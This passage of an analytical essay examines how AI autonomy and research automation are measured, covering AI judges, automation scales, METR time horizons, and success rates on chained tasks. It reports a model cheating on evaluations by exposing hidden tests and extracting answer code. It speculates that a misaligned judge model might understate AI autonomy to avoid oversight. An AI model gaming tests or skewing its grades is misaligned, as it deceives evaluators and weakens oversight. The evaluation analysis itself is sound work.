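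That last assumption is doubtful. If staff used the levels in the judge's proportions, random pairs of staff would agree 49 percent of the time, but real pairs agreed only 35 percent of the time, so staff ratings are probably more spread out. Suppose staff put 10 percent of their ratings at level 1, 25 percent at level 2, 35 percent at level 3, 25 percent at level 4 and 5 percent at level 5, while the judge's proportions stay at 64, 26 and 10 percent. Chance agreement between judge and staff then falls to 31 percent for exact matches and 78 percent for ratings within one level, which makes the judge look much better. To tell which case is closer to the truth, an evaluator needs the full table of paired ratings, showing how often staff chose each level for every level the judge chose.

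A judge can agree with staff more often than staff agree with each other without being a better rater, so the 59 and 35 percent figures don't show that this judge is better. Suppose that for every node, half of the staff say "collaborates", a quarter say "assists" and a quarter say "leads". Two random employees agree 37.5 percent of the time. A judge that always answers "collaborates", without reading anything, matches staff exactly in 50 percent of cases and is always within one level.

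Staff disagreement also limits how well any judge can do. Let $m$ be the share of staff who choose the most common level for a node. The best a judge can do is always pick that level, matching a share $m$ of them. Two employees both pick it with probability $m^2$, so they must agree at least that often. If staff agree 35 percent of the time, then

$$m \leq \sqrt{0.35} \approx 0.59$$

The same limit applies to the average over many nodes. If both figures come from the same staff rating the same nodes, Anthropic's judge has already reached that limit. Reaching it exactly would be surprising, so the figures may come from somewhat different or rather small sets of ratings. Either way, a better judge could hardly score higher against these staff ratings, so Anthropic would learn more by finding out why its employees disagree.

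Engineers who rate the same task differently may be describing different work. Morgeson and Campion note that people with the same job title often do different things, and that researchers struggle to separate these differences from error. One engineer may hand Claude a failed training run and go to lunch, while another checks every command. Ratings of "leads" and "collaborates" would then both be accurate, and it would be a mistake to give "recover failed training runs" a single level. Asking both engineers to rate the same incident would separate differences in their work from differences in how they understand the scale.

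The effect of a rating error also depends on whether it crosses the line between "collaborates" and "leads". If a fifth of the nodes graded "leads" belonged at "collaborates", Claude would lead 21 percent of the work instead of 26, even if the judge was never more than one level off. Rating error does not explain the rise since February as easily. A judge that was equally lenient in both months would also have inflated the February figure, which was under 1 percent. Leniency could account for most of the rise only if it had grown a great deal in six months or if many nodes had moved to just below the line.

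### When a model grades a model

Agreement is evidence of accuracy only if the raters' errors are independent. Morgeson and Campion warn that pressure to conform can raise agreement and so give researchers false confidence in their data. Models can also err together because they may have the same training and read the same documents.

Suppose an incident note reads "Claude found the cause and fixed it", but omits the hour an engineer spent ruling out Claude's first three suggestions. An agent collecting evidence would copy the note, and the judge would grade the node "leads". An employee who wasn't there would probably give the same rating after reading the note, so the two ratings would agree even though both were wrong. This could get worse if Claude writes more of the notes, because more of the record of its work would then be its own account.

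It is hard to predict whether a Claude judge would favour Claude. It might give too much credit to reasoning that resembles its own. But a misaligned model could have an incentive to make AI seem less autonomous than it is, to avoid closer oversight. Evaluators can test for favouritism fairly easily by changing the records so that a fictitious contractor does everything Claude did, asking the judge how far the contractor led the work, and seeing whether the grade changes.

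Park's Korean summary of the index, *Anthropic, 내부의 AI 개발 속도를 측정하는 3가지 지표 공개 공개* (2026), lists several requirements for outside verification, among them validation of the judge by a third party or with another company's model. Another company's model would be less likely to favour Claude, but it would still be grading from the same incomplete notes. Morgeson and colleagues say that job analysis has no gold standard of accuracy. Ratings of AI are easier to check, because some of what they describe leaves direct evidence. For a few hundred tasks, an evaluator could record the whole session and count who proposed the fix that worked, how often a person changed Claude's course, and whether anyone read the result before approving it. If the judge's grades matched those counts, there would be much better reason to trust its grades on the thousands of tasks that nobody recorded.

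Giving outsiders access does not by itself remove the difficulty. When METR studied the acceleration of Anthropic's research, much of the redacted evidence it saw had several plausible interpretations.

### One grade for several kinds of help

Even perfectly accurate raters can record only what their scale allows. Engineers have argued about such scales since at least 1978, when Thomas Sheridan and William Verplank described ten levels of automation for remotely controlled underwater vehicles. Raja Parasuraman, Sheridan and Christopher Wickens developed the idea in *A Model for Types and Levels of Human Interaction with Automation* (2000). At level 1 the person does everything. The computer offers all the options at level 2, a few at level 3 and one at level 4. At level 5 it carries out its suggestion if the person approves, and at level 6 the person has a limited time to veto it. From level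 7 upwards the computer acts without asking. It always tells the person afterwards at level 7, only if they ask at level 8, and only if it decides to at level 9. At level 10 it ignores the person.

Their main addition was to apply levels separately to four functions: gathering information, analyzing it, choosing what to do, and doing it. Two agents can then have very different profiles on the pipeline repair:

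| Function | Agent A | Agent B |
|---|---|---|
| Gathering information | Watches every log, day and night | Reads only the log an engineer gives it |
| Analyzing it | Finds the cause | Finds the cause |
| Choosing what to do | Recommends a fix and waits | Chooses a fix without asking |
| Doing it | Leaves the change to the engineer | Installs the fix and reports it later |

A rater might reasonably give both agents a middling grade on a scale from 0 to 5, since each does a large part of the job. But only Agent B changes a running system before anyone has approved it, which is the important difference for someone worried about danger. Four grades per task would show this difference but require four times as many ratings.

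The two scales also differ at the top. On Epoch AI's scale, "leads" includes human approval, so it matches about level 5 on the ten-level scale. The only grade above that is full autonomy, so it covers everything from an agent that reports each action afterwards to one that ignores people entirely. This makes little difference to Anthropic's August figures, which include no fully autonomous work. If some nodes reach the top grade, the index will need finer levels there to show whether people still learn what the agents have done.

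### Whether automation takes over a share of the work

Sidney Dekker and David Woods rejected this whole approach in *MABA-MABA or Abracadabra?* (2002). The title refers to old lists of what "men are better at" and "machines are better at", which designers used to divide work between the two. Dekker and Woods argued that such lists, and scales of automation levels, treat work as a fixed quantity, so that a machine can take over part of it and leave the rest unchanged. In their view, automation changes what people do and creates new kinds of error. When airlines automated cockpits, for instance, pilots flew less by hand but had to program the computers, keep track of which mode the computers were in and work out why the aircraft was doing something unexpected. Dekker and Woods also considered the number of levels and functions arbitrary, and thought it more useful to ask how to make people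 and automation work well together.

If they are right, "Claude leads 26 percent of the work" is misleading even when every grade is correct. An engineer who used to write a fix and now approves Claude's has a different job, rather than a small part of the old one. Reading unfamiliar code for subtle mistakes may be harder than writing it. A reader commenting on the blog of Redwood Research, an AI safety organization, similarly objects to measuring the fraction of work that AI does, because having AI changes which work a company takes on. Engineers would not have written much of the code that AI now produces, because writing it by hand costs so much more.

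Anthropic's fixed basket partly answers this objection, since a large amount of new, easily produced code does not by itself raise the share. But the basket cannot show how the human part of each node has changed, which is the point in the argument that matters most for oversight.

Jeffrey Bradshaw, Robert Hoffman, Woods and Matthew Johnson extended the criticism to autonomy itself in *The Seven Deadly Myths of "Autonomous Systems"* (2013). One of the myths they reject is that autonomy is a single quantity. They separated self-sufficiency, the ability to manage without help, from self-directedness, the freedom to act without outside control. An agent that could run a whole training project but must ask before each step is highly self-sufficient and barely self-directed. An incompetent agent with an administrator's password and no supervisor is the reverse. A grade that falls when either quality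 falls cannot distinguish these two agents, although a change of permissions alone would make the capable one much more autonomous.

Bradshaw and colleagues also called it a myth that levels of autonomy give developers a sound scientific basis for planning. A machine may manage alone in one situation and need constant help in another, so a level describes it only in particular circumstances. A task force of the US Defense Science Board had already recommended in 2012 that the Department of Defense abandon its debate over levels of autonomy. Bradshaw and colleagues also argued that people and machines still need to work together when machines have greater autonomy. People still have to set goals and deal with situations that the machine cannot handle.

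Defenders of levels can reply that Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens recognized that automation changes human work. They told designers to judge a proposed level first by its effects on people, including mental workload, awareness of the situation, over-reliance and loss of skill. Their scale was for deciding what to automate, and they did not add up levels across tasks to measure how much of a job a machine had taken over. On this reading, much of Dekker and Woods's criticism applies better to an automation index than to the scale that the index resembles.

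There is also evidence that levels of automation predict how well people perform. Linda Onnasch, Wickens and colleagues pooled 18 experiments in *Human Performance Consequences of Stages and Levels of Automation* (2014). With more automation, people generally performed better and had less to do as long as everything worked. When the automation failed, they performed worse and were less aware of what was going on. The harm was most likely once automation went beyond analyzing information and began choosing actions. These results support both sides, because a simple scale predicted them and because they show that automation changes how well people do their remaining work.

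The step from "collaborates" to "leads", where people go from deciding to reviewing, probably crosses that same line. If the finding carries over from the experiments, which mostly used simulated control tasks, engineers in the 26 percent are finishing routine work faster but are less prepared for when Claude is wrong. The automation grade does not measure this, but an evaluator could plant faulty repairs among the ones engineers review and compare how many they catch in nodes graded "leads" and "collaborates".

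## Comparing results on separate tasks with results on whole projects

An evaluator who doubts the ratings can instead give the AI work and check the results. Most such tests use separate tasks with clear answers, but concerns about autonomy involve whole projects, where an AI has to keep many pieces of work consistent with one another for days. Several groups have now tested AI on larger pieces of work, or scored the same work both part by part and as a whole. Their results give some evidence of how well success on the parts predicts success on the whole.

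### How METR works out a time horizon

METR's time horizon is the best-known result from separate tasks. Kwa, West and colleagues proposed it in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025) because benchmark scores had no clear meaning for real work. A score of 70 percent on a set of programming problems is hard to interpret, but most people know roughly how much work a two-hour job involves.

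METR first needs to know how long each task takes a person. According to its *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, it hires professionals in software engineering, machine learning or cybersecurity, with about five years of experience on average, and asks them to finish each task as fast as they can. They generally get the same instructions and tools as the AI. METR then takes the geometric mean of the successful times, which gives very slow attempts less weight than an ordinary average would. If one person takes one hour and another takes four, the geometric mean is two hours, while the ordinary average is two and a half. For tasks without reliable human times, METR uses estimates.

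The AI then attempts each task six times. METR fits a logistic curve to the results, which falls smoothly from near-certain success on short tasks to near-certain failure on long ones:

$$P(t) = \frac{1}{1 + (t/h)^{b}}$$

Here $P(t)$ is the predicted chance of success on a task that takes a person time $t$, $h$ is the 50% time horizon (the task length at which that chance is one half), and $b$ sets how steeply the curve falls. The 80% time horizon, where the predicted chance is 80%, is $h / 4^{1/b}$.

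*tdko's Shortform* (tdo, 2025) gives GPT-5, an OpenAI model from August 2025, a horizon of 2 hours 17 minutes at 50 percent and 25 minutes at 80 percent. Those figures imply that $b$ is about 0.8, and the curve predicts success on about 39 percent of four-hour tasks. A 50 percent success rate is too low to leave an agent repairing the data pipeline alone overnight, but extending the curve to 99 percent reliability would give a horizon of about half a minute. METR doesn't publish figures at that level. In a January 2026 note on the method's limitations, it estimates that doing so would take about 300 highly diverse tasks in each range of lengths, with almost no faulty ones among them. The half-minute is therefore only a rough illustration, but it shows how much the headline horizon depends on the choice of 50 percent.

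The 50 percent success rate also combines tasks that the AI always fails with tasks that it fails only sometimes. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. A two-hour horizon measures how hard a task is for a person, not how long the AI can work alone. When the AI succeeds, it is usually several times faster than a person.

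### The newest measurements

To find the 50 percent point, METR needs tasks that the AI fails, and during 2026 it began to run out of them. In January, METR (2026) enlarged its suite from 170 tasks to 228 and increased the number that take people eight hours or longer from 14 to 31. Claude Opus 4.6, which METR added in February, had a horizon of about 12 hours, with a confidence interval of 5 to 66 hours, according to the newsletter Understanding AI. METR's David Rein called the measurement "extremely noisy".

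METR could only report a horizon of at least 16 hours for Claude Mythos Preview, with an interval from 8.5 to 55 hours. Metavert's *METR Benchmarking* attributes this to the suite having only five tasks, out of 228, that take people 16 hours or longer. METR warns on its page that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with this suite.

Cheating made the problem worse. When METR (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol that June, it detected more cheating than in any other public model it had run with the same agent software. In one task the model packed code into its interim submissions that exposed the hidden tests. In another it extracted source code that contained the expected answer. The resulting time horizon depended on how METR treated these attempts:

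| Treatment of cheating | 50% time horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count it as failure (METR's standard method) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard those attempts | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count it as success | Over 270 hours | Beyond the suite's reliable range |

METR considers none of these a robust measurement. It still concluded, based on other benchmark scores and the long-term trend, that the model could not fully automate AI research. For someone assessing danger, the cheating may matter more than the horizon, because it concerns what the model tends to do when a shortcut is available.

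METR published new measurements on November 20, 2026. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) state in the title of *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that these capabilities are also getting harder to measure. The new suite includes much longer tasks and more open-ended ones. Citing The Information, Faisal (2026) writes in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* that models such as OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that this length is doubling roughly every 3.6 months.

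Outside statisticians and bloggers have checked METR's earlier data, and the trend has held up better than the individual time horizons. METR treats the human times as exact and ignores failed human attempts. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, dropped these simplifications and found that the doubling time changed by less than 10 percent in every variation. But accounting for failed attempts raised the horizons by 28 to 47 percent, and a systematic error as large as the usual difference between two people would raise or lower them by a factor of 2.3.

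At one doubling every 3.6 months, a factor of 2.3 amounts to about four months of progress. A government can rely on such a figure to estimate roughly which year AI will cross a line at 40 hours, but a developer can't rely on it to decide whether a particular model has crossed that line.

*On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) questions whether the time a task takes people measures its difficulty for AI at every task length. In a reanalysis of 228 tasks and 26 AI systems, tasks that take people between 2 and 30 minutes were almost equally hard for AI. That made going from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases. Some of the early growth in the chart therefore required less improvement in AI than it appears to. Outside that range, difficulty rose fairly steadily with the logarithm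 of human time, as METR assumes.

### What the tasks leave out

Transformer's *Against the METR graph* describes people sharing the chart to suggest that AI may soon replace a large proportion of knowledge workers. METR itself says that an eight-hour time horizon does not imply that AI can automate jobs.

One reason is that METR times people who have never seen the project before, so a two-hour task is one that a new hire or a freelancer could do in two hours. An engineer who has maintained the data pipeline for three years might fix the date format in ten minutes because she remembers the last time the supplier changed it. An AI with a two-hour horizon can do what takes the newcomer two hours, but that may save the engineer only ten minutes.

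The tasks are also well specified, so that a program can check the answer. METR's original study found that AI did worse on "messier" tasks. This gap is partly a side effect of training, because developers can turn almost anything a program can grade into training material. METR would therefore have to build more realistic tasks than the AI companies do to avoid overestimating real-world performance. The January note concedes that this is hard.

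Most human projects that last months involve collaboration, but the tasks METR timed were all self-contained, and none required back-and-forth with a person. The note raises the question of what a three-year horizon would mean, since it could describe an AI that can replace someone who gets regular feedback from a manager or one that can do the whole job alone for three years. The tests can't distinguish the two, although working without that feedback is most of what people mean by autonomy.

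The figures also apply mainly to software and research. METR found that horizons for using a computer by looking at the screen were 40 to 100 times shorter, partly because models perceived images poorly. On SWE-Lancer, a set of freelance programming jobs, OpenAI found no correlation between a job's price and a model's success rate, even though price should roughly follow the hours required. The January note does not explain the lack of correlation.

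METR has a good answer to the complaint that its tasks are isolated fragments. It excludes long tasks that people could trivially split up, so a thousand one-hour mathematics problems don't count as a thousand-hour task. Its typical long task is more like debugging a complicated system, where each repair exposes another fault that makes sense only to someone who remembers the earlier ones. To succeed at a 16-hour task, an AI system therefore has to do a good deal of integration within that task, but it doesn't have to fit the result into work that other people are doing at the same time.

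The January note also defends the overall trend, in which task length doubles every six to seven months, and a straight extrapolation of it to one-month tasks (167 working hours) in 2030. Progress has since been faster. If task length doubled every 3.6 months, it would grow from one working week to 167 hours in about seven months, reaching that level in mid-2027.

### When people judge the result as a whole

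As a test, Anthropic gives each new Claude model a program that trains a small AI model and asks it to make the program run as fast as possible. Anthropic reports that Claude Opus 4 made the program about three times faster in May 2025 and that Mythos Preview made it about 52 times faster in April 2026. A skilled researcher would need four to eight hours to make it four times faster. Yet METR's central estimate of how much faster Anthropic was improving its models in October 2026 was only a factor of about two. The 52 and METR's estimate measure different things, and Anthropic warns against reading the 52 as a real-world speedup, but they illustrate how a very large gain on one step can do little for the whole project.

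A closer comparison scores the same work in two ways. Automatic tests check whether a proposed change to a software project works. The project's maintainers, who usually decide whether to merge the change into the shared code, also consider whether it follows the project's conventions and whether the next person will be able to understand it. METR reports that AI performance drops substantially when people score the result as a whole instead of using automatic tests. On SWE-bench, a standard set of real bug reports, maintainers rejected about half of the AI-written changes that had passed the tests, partly because of code quality and broken conventions.

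Those changes came from outdated models, and the gap in code quality has probably narrowed since. Many of Anthropic's staff believed that Claude's code was worse than their own in late 2025 and about as good by May 2026. Staff did not fully agree, and these are opinions from people who work for Claude's developer. Repeating the maintainer comparison with current models would provide better evidence.

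Epoch AI has tested models on something closer to whole projects, using its own staff's work. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) uses jobs that staff do regularly, such as graphic design and planning research projects. A model has to gather context and use tools as an employee would, and Epoch AI judges the result by the standards it applies to people. In an earlier, smaller trial, AI failed every task Anson Ho tried to hand over. By October 2026 the best models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, averaged 65 percent on the scoring rubric.

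A month later, *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reported on six models, including the two that led Epoch AI's general index of AI capabilities. None met the standard the institute expects of an employee.

A rubric is also a form of task decomposition. Because it gives partial credit, a model can earn two thirds of the points with work that a manager would send back. For example, a research plan can have a clear hypothesis, a sensible budget and a well-written summary, but still be useless because the experiment can't test the hypothesis. The 65 percent score is useful for tracking progress between models, but whether the work meets the employee standard is much closer to what a developer needs to know before removing the employee.

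### Where agents fail as tasks get longer

The comparisons so far show that whole pieces of work are harder than their parts but give little idea of what goes wrong. To find out, Wang, Bai and colleagues (2026) lengthened tasks in *The Long-Horizon Task Mirage*. Their benchmark, HORIZON, has more than 700 tasks involving websites, computer operating systems, databases and simulated robots. They made some tasks longer by inserting required steps, such as a permission check, and others by joining several separate tasks into one. GPT-5-mini and Claude Sonnet 4 attempted each set three times, and the study collected more than 3,100 records of agents at work.

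Some decline is inevitable, since each added subtask is another chance to fail, but success didn't fall in proportion to the number of subtasks. It held steady or slipped slightly at first, then dropped abruptly to almost zero. This happened after very few added subtasks on websites, and later on operating systems and databases. The two models also became harder to tell apart once both had started failing, so comparing them on short tasks would have been a poor way to decide which to trust with a long task.

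Wang and colleagues sorted the failures into seven categories with the help of an AI judge. On a sample of 40 failures, agreement corrected for chance was 0.84 out of 1 between the judge and a human expert, and 0.61 between two human experts. Planning errors and forgotten instructions were prominent. In one example, a user tells an agent never to touch the payments section of a database. Much later, the agent proposes deleting an index there, although the instruction is still in its record of the conversation. In another, an agent forgets to exclude deleted records from an early table, and every later analysis reuses that table.

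Each of those later analyses does the right calculation on the data it receives, so an evaluator who graded them one by one might pass them all and miss the fault, which lies in how the steps depend on one another.

The study is weaker evidence about where current models fail. GPT-5-mini was a small model, and Claude Sonnet 4 dates from 2025, when time horizons were a small fraction of today's. The sharp drop has almost certainly moved to longer tasks since then. Wang and colleagues argue that bigger models alone are unlikely to fix these failures and that agents need better planning and memory, but testing two models isn't enough to establish that. The study also makes tasks longer by joining independent ones, which METR doesn't count as added length, though this does test whether an agent can keep several goals in mind.

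### Testing judgment directly

Anthropic has tried to measure a smaller piece of research judgment, the choice of what to do next. It used sessions from January to March 2026 in which its researchers worked with Claude on open-ended problems, such as why a training run kept crashing. In each session it found a moment when the researcher sent the work off course for a while. It showed various Claude models only what had happened before that moment and asked each for a next step. A separate Claude, which could see how the session turned out, judged whether the model's suggestion or the researcher's was better.

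Anthropic chose these 129 moments because the researcher's decision in each had room for improvement. Claude Opus 4.5, the best model of November 2025, beat the researcher 51 percent of the time, and Mythos Preview did so 64 percent of the time in April 2026. Because of how Anthropic chose the moments, these results don't show that Claude now has better research judgment than Anthropic's researchers. On a separate set of 127 moments where the researcher had made a strong decision, the judge preferred the models' suggestions only about 20 percent of the time.

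The two sets allow a rough calculation. If a fraction $q$ of decisions are detours and the rest are strong moves, the model wins overall with probability

$$0.64\,q + 0.20\,(1 - q)$$

which reaches one half only if $q$ is about 0.68. Researchers would have to go off course in two decisions out of three before the model came out ahead. Ordinary decisions, neither detours nor strong moves, are missing from both sets, so the true break-even point could be different.

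Hindsight may exaggerate both results. The judge knew that the researcher's detour had gone badly, but nobody tried the model's suggestion to see whether it would have gone badly too. For the strong moves, hindsight favored the researcher, because the judge knew those moves had worked. A fairer test would be to restart the session from the same moment many times, let the model continue, and compare the findings.

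Comparing one model with the next is safer, because all of them faced the same moments. The rise from 51 to 64 percent is about twice the standard error expected for two independent samples of 129, and reusing the moments probably makes the comparison somewhat more precise, so the improvement is likely real. But the models were tested on one decision at a time, at moments someone else had picked out as important. In a project of its own, a model would have to recognize such moments itself.

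METR's November update includes tasks that require larger judgments. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which relays a report by MIT Technology Review, describes two of them. In one, models designed new evaluations of AI, and METR's staff judged none of the evaluations clearly useful. Designing an evaluation is real AI research, and METR's staff would use the results. In the other task, models graded philosophical arguments and did worse than people. The computer scientist Sayash Kapoor welcomed the more creative tests, was not surprised that models fell short, and said a fuller understanding would take much more work.

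Models have done far better on an open-ended project with a clear measure of success. In April 2026 Anthropic gave a group of Claude agents an open problem in AI safety, which was roughly whether a weaker model can reliably supervise a stronger one. The agents proposed hypotheses, ran experiments and shared their findings. Anthropic measured how far the work closed the gap between the weak supervisor's performance and that of the strong model trained on correct answers. Two human researchers closed 23 percent of the gap in about a week, while the agents closed 97 percent in 800 hours of combined working time, at a cost of about $18,000 in computing.

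This was a whole project in most respects, since the agents designed every experiment themselves. However, people chose the problem and wrote the scoring rule, and the result did not transfer cleanly to full-sized models. The agents scored extremely well, but the score did not measure whether the method would work in production, as Anthropic would eventually want, so somebody still had to check that.

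### How often people step in

Records of everyday work can show how much help an agent needs even when it succeeds. In its post *Research acceleration* (September 2026), OpenAI announced that it had reached its goal of an automated "research intern", a system that carries out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. People still set priorities and judged which results to pursue.

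The same data show what "under human direction" involved. Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI* reports that success rates generally rose between January and July, but that more than half of the successful tasks expected to take a person four to eight hours needed a human to intervene at least once. eWeek's *OpenAI's AI Research Intern Is Here* adds that the figure covers the previous six months. Because it is an average over a period of rapid change, the intervention rate may have been lower by the end.

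A success rate alone would have hidden how often the agents needed help. If agents succeeded on 70 percent of such tasks and needed help on 60 percent of those successes, they would have completed only 28 percent unaided. An engineer might answer a question about a file name or stop the agent from training on the wrong dataset, and each would count as one intervention. An evaluator could learn more by sorting interventions by whether the person supplied missing information, corrected a mistake or changed the goal.

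Anthropic's equivalent figure looks better. On the most open-ended tasks that its staff gave Claude, the success rate reached 76 percent in May 2026, up 50 percentage points in six months. A Claude judge counted a session as a success only if Claude clearly did the job without needing correction. The rate is also measured per session, and an engineer who splits a project into several sessions has already done some of the integration and planning before Claude starts.

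*AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports newer figures, which OpenAI published in November. The company's agents completed 46 percent of research tasks of two to four hours without help. They handled 79 percent of checks on training runs but failed on 75 percent of complex coding tasks for inference, the software that runs finished models. Someone who saw only one of these last two results might either think the agents were ready to work alone or dismiss them, depending on which result it was.

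### Whether the gap is closing

In METR's latest measurements, the best models succeed about half the time on tasks that take a person 40 hours. According to OpenAI's latest figures, agents in its own research complete a little under half of tasks that take about three hours. The ratio between these task lengths is roughly thirteen to one. Part of the difference comes from how task time is measured, since OpenAI's estimates may assume a researcher who knows the project, while METR times newcomers. The models and the mix of tasks may also differ, so the true ratio could easily be five to one or thirty to one.

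If both lengths keep doubling every 3.6 months, the ratio between them will stay at thirteen, which amounts to a delay of only about thirteen months. Agents would complete longer and longer real projects, but their results on projects would continue to lag behind their results on tests. Some evidence supports this picture. METR found similar exponential trends in several other fields, though the horizons started at very different levels. Anthropic's rising success rate on open-ended work and the progress on Epoch AI's tasks also suggest that agents are quickly getting better at larger pieces of work.

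Judgment may not improve at the same pace. Newsroom America explains that reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding success, has driven the gains in coding and mathematics, where a program can check the answer. This method is harder to use when success is vague or takes months to confirm, as when choosing a research direction. Anthropic replies that research taste might be another ability that AI lacks for a while and then acquires, as happened with explaining jokes. It also argues that most progress comes from scaling something up, seeing what breaks and fixing it, which Claude already does well.

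A developer who treats the present gap as a safety margin should therefore expect it to last perhaps a year for projects whose results a program can check. A rise from 51 to 64 percent on hand-picked moments is too little evidence to estimate how long the gap will last for choosing projects.

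## Adding the tasks up

Suppose an AI system restores a broken data pipeline in twenty steps and succeeds at each step 95 percent of the time. An evaluator who averages the steps will give it a score of 95 percent. But if the training team gets sound data only when every step succeeds, and the steps fail independently, the chance of success is

$$0.95^{20} \approx 0.36$$

Both figures come from the same twenty results. Averaging treats each step as useful by itself, while multiplying assumes the whole task fails if any step does. The choice of rule is therefore an assumption about how the steps combine, and here it affects the figure far more than a small error in any one grade.

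### When every step has to succeed

Multiplying the steps' success rates also assumes that nobody recovers from a mistake. If the agent, or someone watching it, catches and fixes 80 percent of failures, each step succeeds with probability $0.95 + 0.05 \times 0.8 = 0.99$, and the chain succeeds 82 percent of the time. Error recovery more than doubles the chain's success rate, but tests of separate steps can miss this effect completely because they usually end when the step fails.

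Leaving a step off the list has the same effect on the estimate as assuming it will always succeed. For example, a list of twenty steps can leave out the nineteen handoffs between them. If each handoff works 97 percent of the time, all nineteen work 56 percent of the time, and including them lowers the estimated chance of success from 82 to 46 percent.

Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, turn the chain around to ask how many steps a model can complete. If it gets each step right with probability $p$, it reaches an overall success rate $s$ at a length of about

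$$H_s = \frac{\ln s}{\ln p}$$

A model that gets each step right 99 percent of the time has an even chance of finishing a 69-step task. Raising its accuracy to 99.9 percent gives it the same chance on a 693-step task, but the gain hardly shows on a benchmark of single steps. Task length can therefore grow exponentially while scores on short tests level off.

The formula assumes that $p$ stays the same throughout, which Sinha and colleagues tested with a simple task that needed no planning or outside knowledge. They gave models a dictionary that assigned a number to each word, then named one word per turn and asked for the running total. Nearly all the models got the first turn right, but when answering without reasoning first, even the best had made a mistake in over half its runs by turn 15. Accuracy on individual turns fell too. When the researchers planted wrong totals in the record of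 earlier turns, the models made more new mistakes, and larger models were just as prone to this.

Models that reasoned before answering did not have this problem, and one of them, GPT-5, completed more than 2,100 steps in a single turn. Current frontier models reason this way, so the experiment is poor evidence that their errors make further errors more likely. It does show that $p$ can depend on earlier errors, which testing each step separately would not reveal.

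### A half-life for AI agents

Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, applied the same reasoning to METR's time horizons, the task lengths at which AI succeeds half the time. Toby Ord, a researcher at Oxford, proposed that an agent has a constant hazard rate, meaning the same chance of failing in each minute of the work, counted in the minutes a person would need. An agent with a 50% time horizon $h$ then succeeds on a task of length $t$ with probability

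$$S(t) = 2^{-t/h}$$

The horizon works like the half-life of a radioactive atom. An agent with an even chance of completing one day's work has a 25 percent chance of completing two days' work. This would explain why an agent that can do an eight-hour task often fails at a sixteen-hour one. In this model, an agent's chance of completing an hour's work is the same whether someone describes it as one task or as six ten-minute tasks. Integrating the tasks therefore makes failure more likely only through the time it adds, which critics of task decomposition deny.

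The model predicts that the horizon for 80 percent success is about a third of the horizon for 50 percent. For Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the best model in METR's original study, the horizons were 15 and 59 minutes, a ratio of about a quarter. Ord considered that close enough, given the noise. But Kwa and colleagues found that 80 percent horizons were generally between a sixth and a quarter of 50 percent horizons, so agents were less reliable on shorter tasks than a constant hazard implies.

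Ord, in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*, gave up the hypothesis in February 2026. A reanalysis of METR's data had fitted a Weibull curve, which has one more parameter:

$$S(t) = 2^{-(t/h)^k}$$

When $k$ is 1, this is the constant-hazard model. When $k$ is below 1, the rate of failure falls as the task goes on. The estimates were about 0.6 for AI agents and 0.37 for people. The difference matters a great deal to anyone who needs high reliability. Applied to an agent with a 40-hour horizon, like the best models in METR's latest tests, the two curves give these task lengths:

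| Success rate required | Constant hazard ($k = 1$) | Falling hazard ($k = 0.6$) |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 40 hours | 40 hours |
| 80% | 13 hours | 6 hours |
| 90% | 6 hours | 1.7 hours |
| 99% | 35 minutes | 2 minutes |

METR's logistic curve fits the data about as well as the Weibull curve, but according to Ord it gives a 99 percent horizon twenty times as long. None of these curves is a reliable basis for deciding how long an agent can safely work alone.

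A falling curve also does not necessarily mean that agents become more reliable as they work. Suppose half of all tasks have a half-life of one hour and the other half have a half-life of ten hours. Lengthening tasks from zero to one hour reduces successes by 28 percent, but lengthening them from nine to ten hours reduces the remaining successes by only 7 percent, because by then nearly all of them are on the easier tasks. The hazard seems to fall even though it is constant within every task. *Within-task hazards of AI agents* (Zhao, 2026) proves that the curves METR and others fit to this kind of data can never rule out a hazard that rises within each task.

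Repeated runs give more information about how the hazard changes during a task. If the hazard is constant, an agent is as likely to succeed twice at a one-hour task as to succeed once at a two-hour task of the same kind. If the hazard falls, two successes at the short task are less likely than one at the long task. Zhao applied this test to METR's data and found no model with clear evidence of a falling hazard. For the five most capable models in METR's older data, the runs pointed to a hazard that rises over at least part of the task. In the newer data, that result disappeared when Zhao used only tasks that people had actually timed. The test also assumes that long tasks are no harder per minute than short ones, which can't be confirmed from the data. Zhao recommends giving agents the same task at several lengths.

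In other kinds of work, success falls much more slowly with task length than it would in a chain of steps. *Crashing Waves vs. Rising Tides* (Mertens, Kuzee and colleagues, 2026) draws on over 60,000 judgments by experienced workers of AI output on text-based tasks from O\*NET. In an earlier version, Mertens and colleagues estimated that making a task ten times longer lowered success from 60 percent to about 52 percent. A constant hazard would have lowered it to $0.6^{10}$, or 0.6 percent. They detected no decline with length in about three quarters of the job families.

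One explanation they offer is that the decline depends on how many steps build on earlier ones. A market survey with ten separate country profiles takes ten times as long to write as one profile, but a mistake in the profile of Peru does not affect the profile of Japan. The standard was also lenient, since an answer passed if a manager would accept it as minimally sufficient. Even so, the contrast with METR's software tasks is large enough to show that no single rule for combining steps suits all work, so an evaluator has to find out which parts depend on which.

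### Turning a share of the work into a speed-up

A forecast of how fast AI research will go needs a rule for combining times as well as success rates. Amdahl's law gives the speed-up of a whole job when a fraction $f$ of its original time becomes $s$ times faster:

$$\text{speed-up} = \frac{1}{(1 - f) + f/s}$$

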